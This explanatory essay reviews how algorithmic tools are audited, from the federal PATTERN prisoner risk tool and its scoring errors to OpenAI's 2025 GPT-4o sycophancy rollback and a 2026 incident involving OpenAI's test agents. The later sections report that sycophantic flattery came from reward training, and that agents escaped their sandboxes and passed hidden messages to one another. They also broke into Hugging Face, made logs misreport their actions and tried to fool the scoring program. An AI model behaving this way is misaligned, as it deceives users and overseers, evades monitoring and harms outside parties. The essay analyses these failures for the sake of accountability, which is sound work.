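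Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes. Those at minimum or low risk earn another five if their risk has not risen over two assessments. Over twelve 30-day periods, a low-risk prisoner who earns the extra days each time gets 180 days of credit, and a medium-risk prisoner gets 120. The line between low and medium also affects who can use the credits. WXXI News' *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners* (2022) quotes a lawyer saying the tool divides prisoners into people who can get out early and people who can't. That is roughly right, because a medium- or high-risk prisoner generally needs a warden's approval to use credits for an earlier release.

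*2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), from the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, includes a scoring guide that shows how a prisoner can move from medium to low risk. Suppose a man of 40 has a high school diploma, a clean prison record and seven criminal history points, and needs drug treatment but hasn't had it. On the general scale he gets 21 points for age and 24 for criminal history, minus 2 for the diploma. His total of 43 is medium risk, which starts at 40. He would become low risk if he completed residential drug treatment, which takes off 4 points, or when he turned 41, which takes off 7.

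Congress wanted scores that prisoners could change by their own efforts, so the National Institute of Justice checked how much of the change in scores came from ageing alone. Men's general scores fell by an average of 7.5 points between their first and last assessments, and age accounted for 32% of that fall. Age accounted for 47% of the fall on the men's violence scale.

### Four versions and their errors

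| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| First release | July 2019 | |
| 1.2 | January 2020 | Two items dropped after public comment; first version in use |
| 1.2, corrected | Early 2021 | Scoring errors fixed |
| 1.3 | April 2022 | Inputs measured correctly, points recalculated, new cut-offs |

The two dropped items were age at first conviction and whether the person had surrendered voluntarily. The National Institute of Justice says they were thought to worsen racial disparities.

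The law gave the department 210 days to develop the tool, and a government shutdown took up part of that time. In 2020 the National Institute of Justice hired two outside researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to carry out the annual review. They went back to the original data and code before testing anything. The institute's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports their findings.

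Some of the errors were slips in the published scoring guide. The women's violence scale gave up to 20 points for criminal history when it should have given up to 10. A woman with the longest record and no other points would have scored 20 (medium risk) instead of 10 (low risk). Two other items had the wrong points, and one cut-off was off by two.

Other errors were in the data used to fit the formula. The developers had measured 12 of the items on the day of release, although prison staff have to score them earlier, at an assessment. They had also counted joining a programme as completing it, and each day in a prison factory job as a separate work programme. Staff then entered correct information into a formula fitted to data that had been measured differently. When the reviewers corrected the data and refitted the model, 37 of the 60 weights changed.

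A check of the predictions alone could easily have missed these faults. Version 1.2 had AUCs of 0.77 to 0.79 in the developers' tests, which used the same wrongly measured inputs and the correct points. The faults were differences between the tested model and the one staff used, so the reviewers had to read the code and the scoring forms to find them.

The reviewers then scored everyone in federal prison on 28 November 2020 with version 1.2 and a provisional version 1.3. Of 130,669 people, 14,170 were in a different category under version 1.3, but only 5,478 of them crossed the line between low and medium risk, 2,893 to the lower side. The reviewers first promised to reassess all 14,170, but in a corrected edition of the review they reduced the number to 1,745, the people affected by errors in the scoring guide. The attorney general had not yet approved version 1.3. WXXI News's figure of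 "about 14,000" people in the wrong category matches the 14,170.

The institute said nobody had lost credits through the errors, because the pandemic had stopped most programmes. But the score was also one factor in deciding whom to send home during the pandemic. Staff also kept using the old weights for 15 months after the review had shown that the weights were based on badly measured inputs. The department wanted its advisory committee to examine the new method first, which is a fair reason for some delay. But the department could still have told the 2,893 people that a corrected tool would probably rate them lower.

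Version 1.3's reported accuracy was no higher than that of earlier versions. The National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), a summary of the review that introduced version 1.3, gives AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79. This isn't evidence that the revision made the tool worse, because the older figures came from inputs that included information from after the assessment, which made the test easier than the real task.

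### New cut-offs and the racial gap

In April 2022 the attorney general also changed the cut-offs on both general scales. For men, low risk now runs from 6 to 39 points. In version 1.2 it ran from 9 to 30, but the ranges aren't comparable because the points for each item also changed. The institute says the new cut-offs reduced the tool's racial impact.

A cut-off can change how many people from each group fall in each category, but it can't correct for differences between groups in what the same score means. Among people to whom the tool gives the same score, some groups reoffend less than others. The National Institute of Justice measured these differences for 40,293 people released between October 2018 and September 2019. The table shows how each group's reoffending rate differed, in percentage points, from that of white people of the same sex with the same score. A negative number means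 that the tool overstates the group's risk relative to white people.

| Group | General, men | General, women | Violent, men | Violent, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | −7.9 | +4.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | −4.4 | +1.3 | +0.9* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −9.9* | −2.1* | −3.3* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +11.1 | +1.4* | +2.2* |

\* Not statistically significant.

The two scales err in opposite directions for Black men, so correcting both would help some of them and hurt others. The general scale matters most to people who miss the lower-risk group only because of their score on it. They made up 7% of men and 12% of women.

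WXXI News reports a different comparison, from the American Civil Liberties Union, in which 7% of Black people and 21% of white people were rated minimum risk. Groups can differ in how often they reoffend, so this gap alone doesn't show that the tool is wrong. Within three years, 50% of the Black men and 43% of the white men had reoffended. The ratings for women are harder to defend, because Black women reoffended less often than white women (27% against 34%) but were slightly more likely to be rated medium or high risk (21% against 20%).

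All these rates depend on arrests. If police are more likely to arrest a Black man than a white man for the same conduct, the true overstatement for Black men is larger than 6.6 points. In September 2023 the prison service began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a record of new convictions, which could replace arrests as the label. A year later the institute did not know when the record would be ready. Using convictions would exclude arrests that did not lead to one, but convictions also start with an arrest, so the change would probably solve only part of the problem.

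Men and women in the same risk category reoffended at similar rates. About 31% of low-risk men and 34% of low-risk women reoffended, compared with 59% of medium-risk men and 56% of medium-risk women.

The law requires the department to reduce disparities "to the greatest extent possible". The institute calls the unequal predictions its leading concern, and it added a statistician to the team in 2023. It also found that version 1.3 had neither caused nor solved the problem, and that the overstatement for Black women had grown from 6.9 to 7.9 points in one year. In its defence, the institute says that definitions of fairness conflict, as in the COMPAS dispute, and that having five groups makes the conflict harder to resolve. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this gap grew.

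### An annual review that trails the tool

PATTERN came into use in January 2020. Everyone in the 2024 review had left prison by September 2019, so the reviewers had to calculate the scores they would have received. The test avoids the selective labels problem seen in bail decisions, because all these people were released and PATTERN had not influenced their outcomes. But it can't show how well the tool works once it does affect which courses prisoners take and when they go home.

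The next group, released in the year to September 2020, would be the first to include people with real scores. The institute warned that the results would be hard to interpret because the pandemic changed both early releases and policing.

Reviews appeared in January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024. As of January 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA*, the official list of these documents, included no later test of PATTERN's predictions. Even a review published on time would be about four years behind, because the department has to wait three years for outcomes and then analyse them. The one- and two-year results it now calculates could give an earlier warning.

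### Comparing two versions on the same people

The reviewers' comparison of versions 1.2 and 1.3 showed who would change category, but not whether the changes were right. To find out, the department could use both versions to score people who have already been released, relying only on what staff knew at the time, and compare the scores with what happened after their release.

Such a test needs surprisingly few outcomes. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, starts from the fact that where two models make the same prediction, they are both right or both wrong. Only the disagreements can affect which model makes fewer errors. For a yes-or-no prediction, this gives

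change in error rate = share of cases where the models disagree × (share of those the new model gets wrong − share it gets right).

In the November 2020 prison population, the two versions put 5,478 of 130,669 people (4.2%) on different sides of the line between low and medium. Even without outcome data, the formula shows that the new version can't have raised or lowered the error rate by more than 4.2 percentage points. If the new version classified 60% of those 5,478 people correctly, the error rate would change by 4.2% × (40% − 60%), a drop of 0.8 points. About 1,100 fewer people would be misclassified, with a 95% interval of roughly 950 to 1,240.

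If an organisation can tolerate a change as large as the disagreement rate, it can approve an update without collecting outcomes. Otherwise, it checks a sample of the disagreements. With disagreement at 4%, that requires about one twenty-fifth as many checked cases as sampling from everyone. Balachandran tested the method by replaying thousands of audits. Those that needed outcomes used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for ordinary random sampling. The calculation also allows auditors to look at results as they come in and stop when they have enough, which would invalidate a standard test.

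These results come from one independent researcher's preprint, and others still need to confirm them. The saving would mean little for PATTERN, because arrest records already exist, but it would help a hospital that has to pay doctors to review each patient's file. The main guarantee excludes calibration, so it couldn't show whether an update had reduced PATTERN's overstatement of risk for Black prisoners. The formula also gives every error the same weight, although wrongly delaying a release and wrongly granting one cause different harms.

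### Did the gap between groups shrink?

An organisation that claims an update made its model fairer has to compare two gaps, and this is harder than comparing two error rates. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, studied the problem with simulations. They kept a frozen copy of the original model, ran it and the updated model on the same new cases, and measured

change in gap = size of the updated model's gap − size of the frozen model's gap,

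averaged over several periods. The gap is the difference between two groups in, for example, the share of true cases the model catches.

Chance makes small gaps look bigger than they are. Suppose the frozen model catches exactly half the true cases in both groups. The two measured rates will still differ a little in any sample, and because the size of a difference is never negative, these differences don't cancel out. With 500 true cases from one group and 2,000 from the other, the average measured gap is 2 points when the real gap is zero. If the updated model has a real gap of 5 points, its measured gap will be about right. The audit will then show an average increase of 3 points when the real increase is 5. Averaging ten periods makes the estimate steadier, but it will still be about 3.

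The method of calculating uncertainty also matters. Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 audits in one simulated setting and calculated 95% intervals from the same data in two common ways. An audit reached a verdict only if its interval lay within a half-point margin or clearly to one side of it.

| | Percentile interval | Basic interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals that contained the true change | 92.2% | 84.6% |
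| Correct verdicts | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong verdicts | 3 | 43 |
| No verdict | 1,919 | 1,581 |

The second method gave far more answers, but about one in ten was wrong, and 13 of the wrong answers were that the gap had shrunk. An organisation could choose the method that gives the result it wants, so it should set the method and the margin before it sees the data.

It should also publish each group's own rate. On PATTERN's general scale, 41% of the Black men who did not reoffend were classified as medium or high risk, compared with 19% of the white men. An update that raised the white men's rate to 30% would halve the gap without lowering the rate for Black men.

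Both methods compare predictions and need outcomes that neither model has altered. Once PATTERN affects releases, the department would need different evidence, such as results from a lottery for some programme places, to learn whether using the new version reduces reoffending.

### What four other regimes require

An audit also goes out of date when the owner changes the model. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes that the owner tell the auditor in advance what kinds of model it may switch to. The auditor then identifies which of those models would keep the measured property, such as equal approval rates for two groups. The work is mostly theoretical, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which also regulates medical devices, already has a similar scheme in practice.

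The maker of an AI medical device can submit a change plan to the FDA along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will test each one, and the risks. If the FDA authorises it, the company can release updates that fit the plan without a new application. For example, a company might plan to retrain an X-ray program on images from new hospitals and release the new version only if it still finds at least 90% of fractures in a fixed test set. The company must therefore state its standard before it sees the result, which most of the hospital improvement teams failed to do.

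Banks have audited outcomes the longest, a practice they call back-testing. The 2011 guidance called for them to compare forecasts with actual results from a period not used to build the model, and to add shorter-term checks where the final results take years. Its 2026 replacement still calls for such checks but does not have the force of law, so its effect depends on how closely examiners look.

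The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in policing, credit and hiring. Under Article 72, as Balachandran summarises it, providers must monitor their systems after release in proportion to the risk. They must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Article 15(4) is unusual because it explicitly mentions feedback loops. If a system continues to learn in use, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. This wording fits a crime forecast that updates itself every night. It is less clear whether it covers a hospital model that staff retrain by hand once a year, although the loop can be just as harmful.

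These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

US federal agencies have their own rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The White House budget office issued these rules in April 2025 in memo M-25-21. Agencies must test such a system before use, write an impact assessment, monitor it for poor performance and harm, and give affected people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, after which they must stop using any system that falls short unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

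| Regime | Main duty after release | What happens when the model changes | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Test each planned update against set criteria | No new application if the change fits the plan | Optional, but binding once authorised |
| Bank guidance | Compare forecasts with outcomes | The bank validates important changes | No force of law |
| EU AI Act | Monitor performance and limit feedback loops | Substantial changes need a new assessment, unless planned at the start | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
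| Memo M-25-21 | Monitor performance and harm | The agency reviews its assessment | Binds federal agencies, with waivers |

Of the five, only the First Step Act requires a published annual test of the tool's predictions against outcomes. None requires evidence that people fare better because of the model.

The Treasury inspector general found that two of five uses of AI at the US tax agency had no impact assessment. Five is too few to judge the government as a whole. But agencies record the benefit they expect in the assessment, so without one, a later auditor has no prediction to compare with the results.

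### The dispute at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs decides claims for disability benefits, and the law requires it to help veterans gather evidence, such as medical records. Recorded errors in this work rose from about 66,000 in 2021 to over 329,000 in 2026. The department automated more of its claims process over the same years, but it denies that automation caused the rise.

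The two totals aren't enough to answer the question, partly because they don't include the number of claims. Congress made many more veterans eligible in 2022, so claims may have risen too. They would have had to increase fivefold for errors per claim to stay level. If they only doubled, errors per claim rose about two and a half times.

The second is how hard the department looked for errors. If reviewers checked one claim in ten in 2021 and one in two in 2026, they would record five times as many errors even if the quality of the work hadn't changed. Reviewers may also find a mistake years after the decision, so the department should count errors by the date of the decision.

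With those figures, analysts could compare automated claims with manual ones. If the department automated the easiest claims first, a simple comparison would make automation look safer than it is. A fairer analysis would compare claims for the same condition before and after the department began automating them, using conditions still handled manually over the same months to account for new staff, new rules and the surge in claims.

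Random assignment would give the clearest answer. The department could send some eligible claims through the automated process and others to staff, then have experienced reviewers check a sample from each group without knowing how the claims had been handled. By the same standards as the lender's audit, distinguishing a 10% error rate from a 12% one would take about 3,800 claims in each group. Reviewers should also record which piece of evidence was missing and whether software or a person failed to request it, because a faulty records search and a rushed employee require different fixes.

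Even this trial could miss errors caused by higher workloads. If automation leads managers to expect more decisions a day from everyone, staff may make more mistakes on the claims they still handle by hand. Errors would then rise in both groups, and comparing them would show no difference. To detect this effect, the department would have to introduce automation in some offices before others, in random order, and count the errors on all their claims.

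## OpenAI's release decisions: the GPT-4o rollback and the agent incidents of 2026

The First Step Act specifies what the Justice Department must test and publish each year. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, mostly made those choices itself when its checks failed. In April 2025, it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing, which could run programs as well as write text, broke into another company's computers. In both cases, training had rewarded results that looked good without taking enough account of how the model got them.

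### How users' ratings entered the reward

In April 2025 ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, a model that had received five major updates in a year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company made them. Developers train the model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models.

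The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

Changes that are harmless separately can together make training favour flattery. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the reward, the honest answer scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66, so training favours honesty. The result is the same if the 20% goes instead to another signal that gives the same scores as the ratings. With both changes in place, the main signal makes up only 60% of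 the reward, and training favours the flattering answer, which scores 0.72 against 0.68 for the honest one. OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

Three days earlier, on 29 April 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called that explanation "paper thin". The programmer Simon Willison had also found it thin, but he welcomed the longer account and compared it to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

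### Why OpenAI released the update

Before release, the update generally looked good in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but did not require a sycophancy test before releasing a model.

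The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. A model trained to win approval will probably get more of it in a trial. The trial also measured which of two answers users preferred and how much they used the product, but flattery could improve those figures too. The lender that checked its model only against the six-month label had the same difficulty.

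OpenAI chose the users' ratings over the testers' unease, and later described this as "the wrong call". The decision may look worse in hindsight than it was, because testers may also have felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. OpenAI doesn't say in its accounts how often that happened. If the company recorded every such warning and compared it with what users experienced after release, it would know how much weight to give the next one.

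### The rollback and the promised changes

The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was behaving badly. It was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

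| What changed | Change | Status on 2 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | New instructions, then a return to the previous version | Done |
| Objective | Give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction | Under way |
| Objective | Train the model explicitly against sycophancy | Announced |
| Release procedure | Test for sycophancy before release | Under way |
| Release procedure | Block a launch over behaviour such as deception, even if user trials look good | Promised |
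| Release procedure | Let volunteers try some updates early | Planned |

The rollback removed the faulty update within days, faster than a hospital or a court can usually undo a bad decision. But it only restored the old model, so OpenAI's ability to catch a similar fault next time depended on the other changes.

The new objective, long-term satisfaction, is still a proxy. It should penalise advice users come to regret, but someone with a false belief may be happy for months with a chatbot that supports it. Georgetown Law's July 2025 *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of the people who judge them instead of improving their answers. Asking users for their judgement later leaves some of those quirks in place. OpenAI would also need evidence from outside the conversation, such as whether the advice was right.

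### An earlier experiment and a later measurement

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already shown how training on user feedback can go wrong. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others normally. Further safety training, or a second model that filtered out bad answers, helped in some settings and backfired in others.

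A user trial could easily miss manipulation that affects only a few users. If manipulation raised approval from 60% to 90% among 2% of users and changed nothing for the rest, average approval would rise by 0.6 percentage points, and the model would look slightly better to the developer. The experiment used simulated users, so it shows what this kind of training can produce but not how often such manipulation happened in ChatGPT.

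OpenAI didn't report how common sycophancy was before or after the rollback in either of its 2025 accounts. That August, it published figures in its system card for GPT-5, a report on the new model's safety tests. In a preliminary sample of real answers, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The drop is encouraging, but OpenAI graded its own model, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. The comparison can't separate the effect of the new objective from that of the new tests.

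### The break-in at Hugging Face

The 2025 changes mostly concerned what OpenAI released to users, but the model behind most of the July 2026 incident was a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. Agents that should have worked alone found a way to leave each other messages and reach the internet. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data and passwords for the company's systems.

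Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on OpenAI's network on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and was told they already had been.

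### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The agents had left their first message for one another on 12 May, during training. In late May an internal team noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded a shared software service and caused an outage. Security staff closed one of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again.

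This was a narrow form of single-loop learning. Staff repaired the service but did not ask why the agents had been using it so heavily. According to OpenAI, the people leading the repair did not know about the messages, so the company had not come to accept the behaviour as normal, the way NASA came to accept O-ring damage. The information existed but had not reached the people who decided to restart.

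Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In 2025, the expert testers' unease had at least reached the people who approved the launch of the GPT-4o update.

### What OpenAI found and changed in August

OpenAI traced the incident partly to tasks that may have been impossible. Before July, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from this group. An agent that couldn't succeed honestly had no good way to stop, and the agents that kept going longest took the most risks.

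Training had probably made this worse. OpenAI found that attempts at complicated cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. When cheating produces a correct-looking answer, training rewards it and makes it more likely. OpenAI says this feedback loop "may have contributed" to what the agents did in July.

The agents gained nothing by it, because they already had answers that would have passed and OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had found them. The agents had believed that the scoring program would check this too.

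OpenAI's response again covered the model, the objective and the procedure. The company removed its own researchers' access to the prototype. It made more use of scoring that considers how an agent completed a task and rewards it for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. It also isolated its sandboxes more strictly and wrote clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

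The largest procedural change was to monitoring. Automated monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts, and alert staff to dangerous behaviour. OpenAI already used them on many training runs but not on the tests that led to the break-in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that they now cover all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at or above a set level of capability use tools. This adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

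That pause applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. On 26 August some research was slowly restarting, but OpenAI was still delaying its largest planned training run until it had more evidence that its models would behave as intended. In 2025 it had promised to block launches over a model's behaviour, and this time it delayed training for a similar reason.

OpenAI says a retrospective test showed that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But during the investigation, it had used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If those improvements are part of the current system, the test was too easy, like Allegheny County's first accuracy test. A fairer test would use incidents that OpenAI had not used to design the monitors.

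In a later test, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This result is harder to turn into a remedy because OpenAI had left some protections off to measure the most its models could do. Switching them all on would make the test safer but less informative. Monitoring avoids this trade-off because it can stop a dangerous run without changing how the model behaves until then.

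OpenAI had also revised its safeguards after earlier incidents. It says it paused internal use of another long-running model and built new tests from what that model had done. Such tests should catch the same behaviour if it recurs, but they are less likely to catch new behaviour.

### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited three people from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the incident, and their report came out on the same day as the company's. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

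The investigators also corrected OpenAI's first account, given in July, that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. They found that most agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the answers more securely would therefore not have stopped an agent that was looking for a way around the scoring.

The team spent six days at OpenAI, having originally agreed to two. OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more data each time, and they revised their report substantially after both visits. They read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. This is much better access than outsiders had to Epic's sepsis model or PredPol, but it had limits:

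- The agreed questions left out the earlier training incidents, the strength of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned changes.
- The investigators couldn't run the prototype themselves and did not see OpenAI's report before publication.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information. The investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.
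- There was too much material for three people, so AI agents did much of the analysis. Greenblatt wrote that their output was often wrong or overconfident, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.

The record was also not fully reliable, because the agents being audited could alter it. A lender's loan records may be incomplete, but they don't have this problem. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had made the log misreport what they had done, usually to test ways of fooling the scoring program. The investigators found only small, obvious cases but could not rule out better-hidden ones.

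METR took no payment for the work, apart from free use of OpenAI's models. But it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. Wijk and colleagues say these concerns influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that investigators should have the access and editorial independence of US air-crash investigators, by law if necessary.

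METR itself wants investigations to go further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation would examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. It could take weeks or months. The August investigation established much about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI's changes would work.

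### The September incident

In September, the month after the two reports, another OpenAI research model got out of its restricted environment. It used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI says it contained the incident. The company again paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed on 1 October.

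The recurrence is evidence that the August changes to isolation were incomplete. OpenAI had said that it was building controls to stop one compromised component from opening a path to the internet by itself, and that some systems still needed upgrades. It had also tested its defences during the August pause, but the September exercise still revealed new flaws, and there is no strong reason to think it revealed them all.

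The first revision may have had some effect. According to OpenAI, the agents spent days inside another company's systems in July, while the September access was limited. To compare the periods properly, an auditor would need to know how many test and training runs took place in each, how many times agents tried to get out, and how long OpenAI took to notice those attempts.

A period without incidents after the restart would not prove much either. The July and September incidents were about two months apart. If serious incidents continued at that average rate, about half of all six-week periods would contain none by chance.

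The larger counts do not show a trend either. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but it has been reviewing its records since July, and searching harder finds more cases, as happened with the TCAS reversal fault.

METR and Redwood published another review on 22 October, based on a pilot carried out earlier in 2026. It found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

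### Embedded assessors and the lawsuit

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on ITPro's and Mother Jones's reports of the announcement and on Apollo's published terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
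|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Model behaviour and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's tests of model behaviour miss | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
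| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it. This is much broader than the August investigation, which covered a single incident and excluded the safeguards.

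Critics say it still falls short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones objects that a company which approves the assessors and chooses whom they interview is not under independent review. (Its parent company is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.)

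Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

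As part of its work on monitoring, METR could add a check that the August investigation left out. It could stage harmless violations during a run, without warning the staff on duty, and record how many the monitors catch and how long people take to respond. If the monitors caught all of 60 staged violations, their true miss rate would probably be below 5%. Showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 staged violations with none missed. The staged violations would have to differ from the July behaviour, or the check would have the same weakness as OpenAI's retrospective test.

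California sued OpenAI on the day the programme was announced. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the July attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, and described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

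No court has yet tested Bonta's allegations. The late-May warning gives them some support, though knowing that agents were breaking rules inside OpenAI is different from foreseeing an attack on another company. If the case goes far enough, the court could order OpenAI to hand over the internal messages that its invited assessors cannot read, including those between staff from late May to the restart in July.
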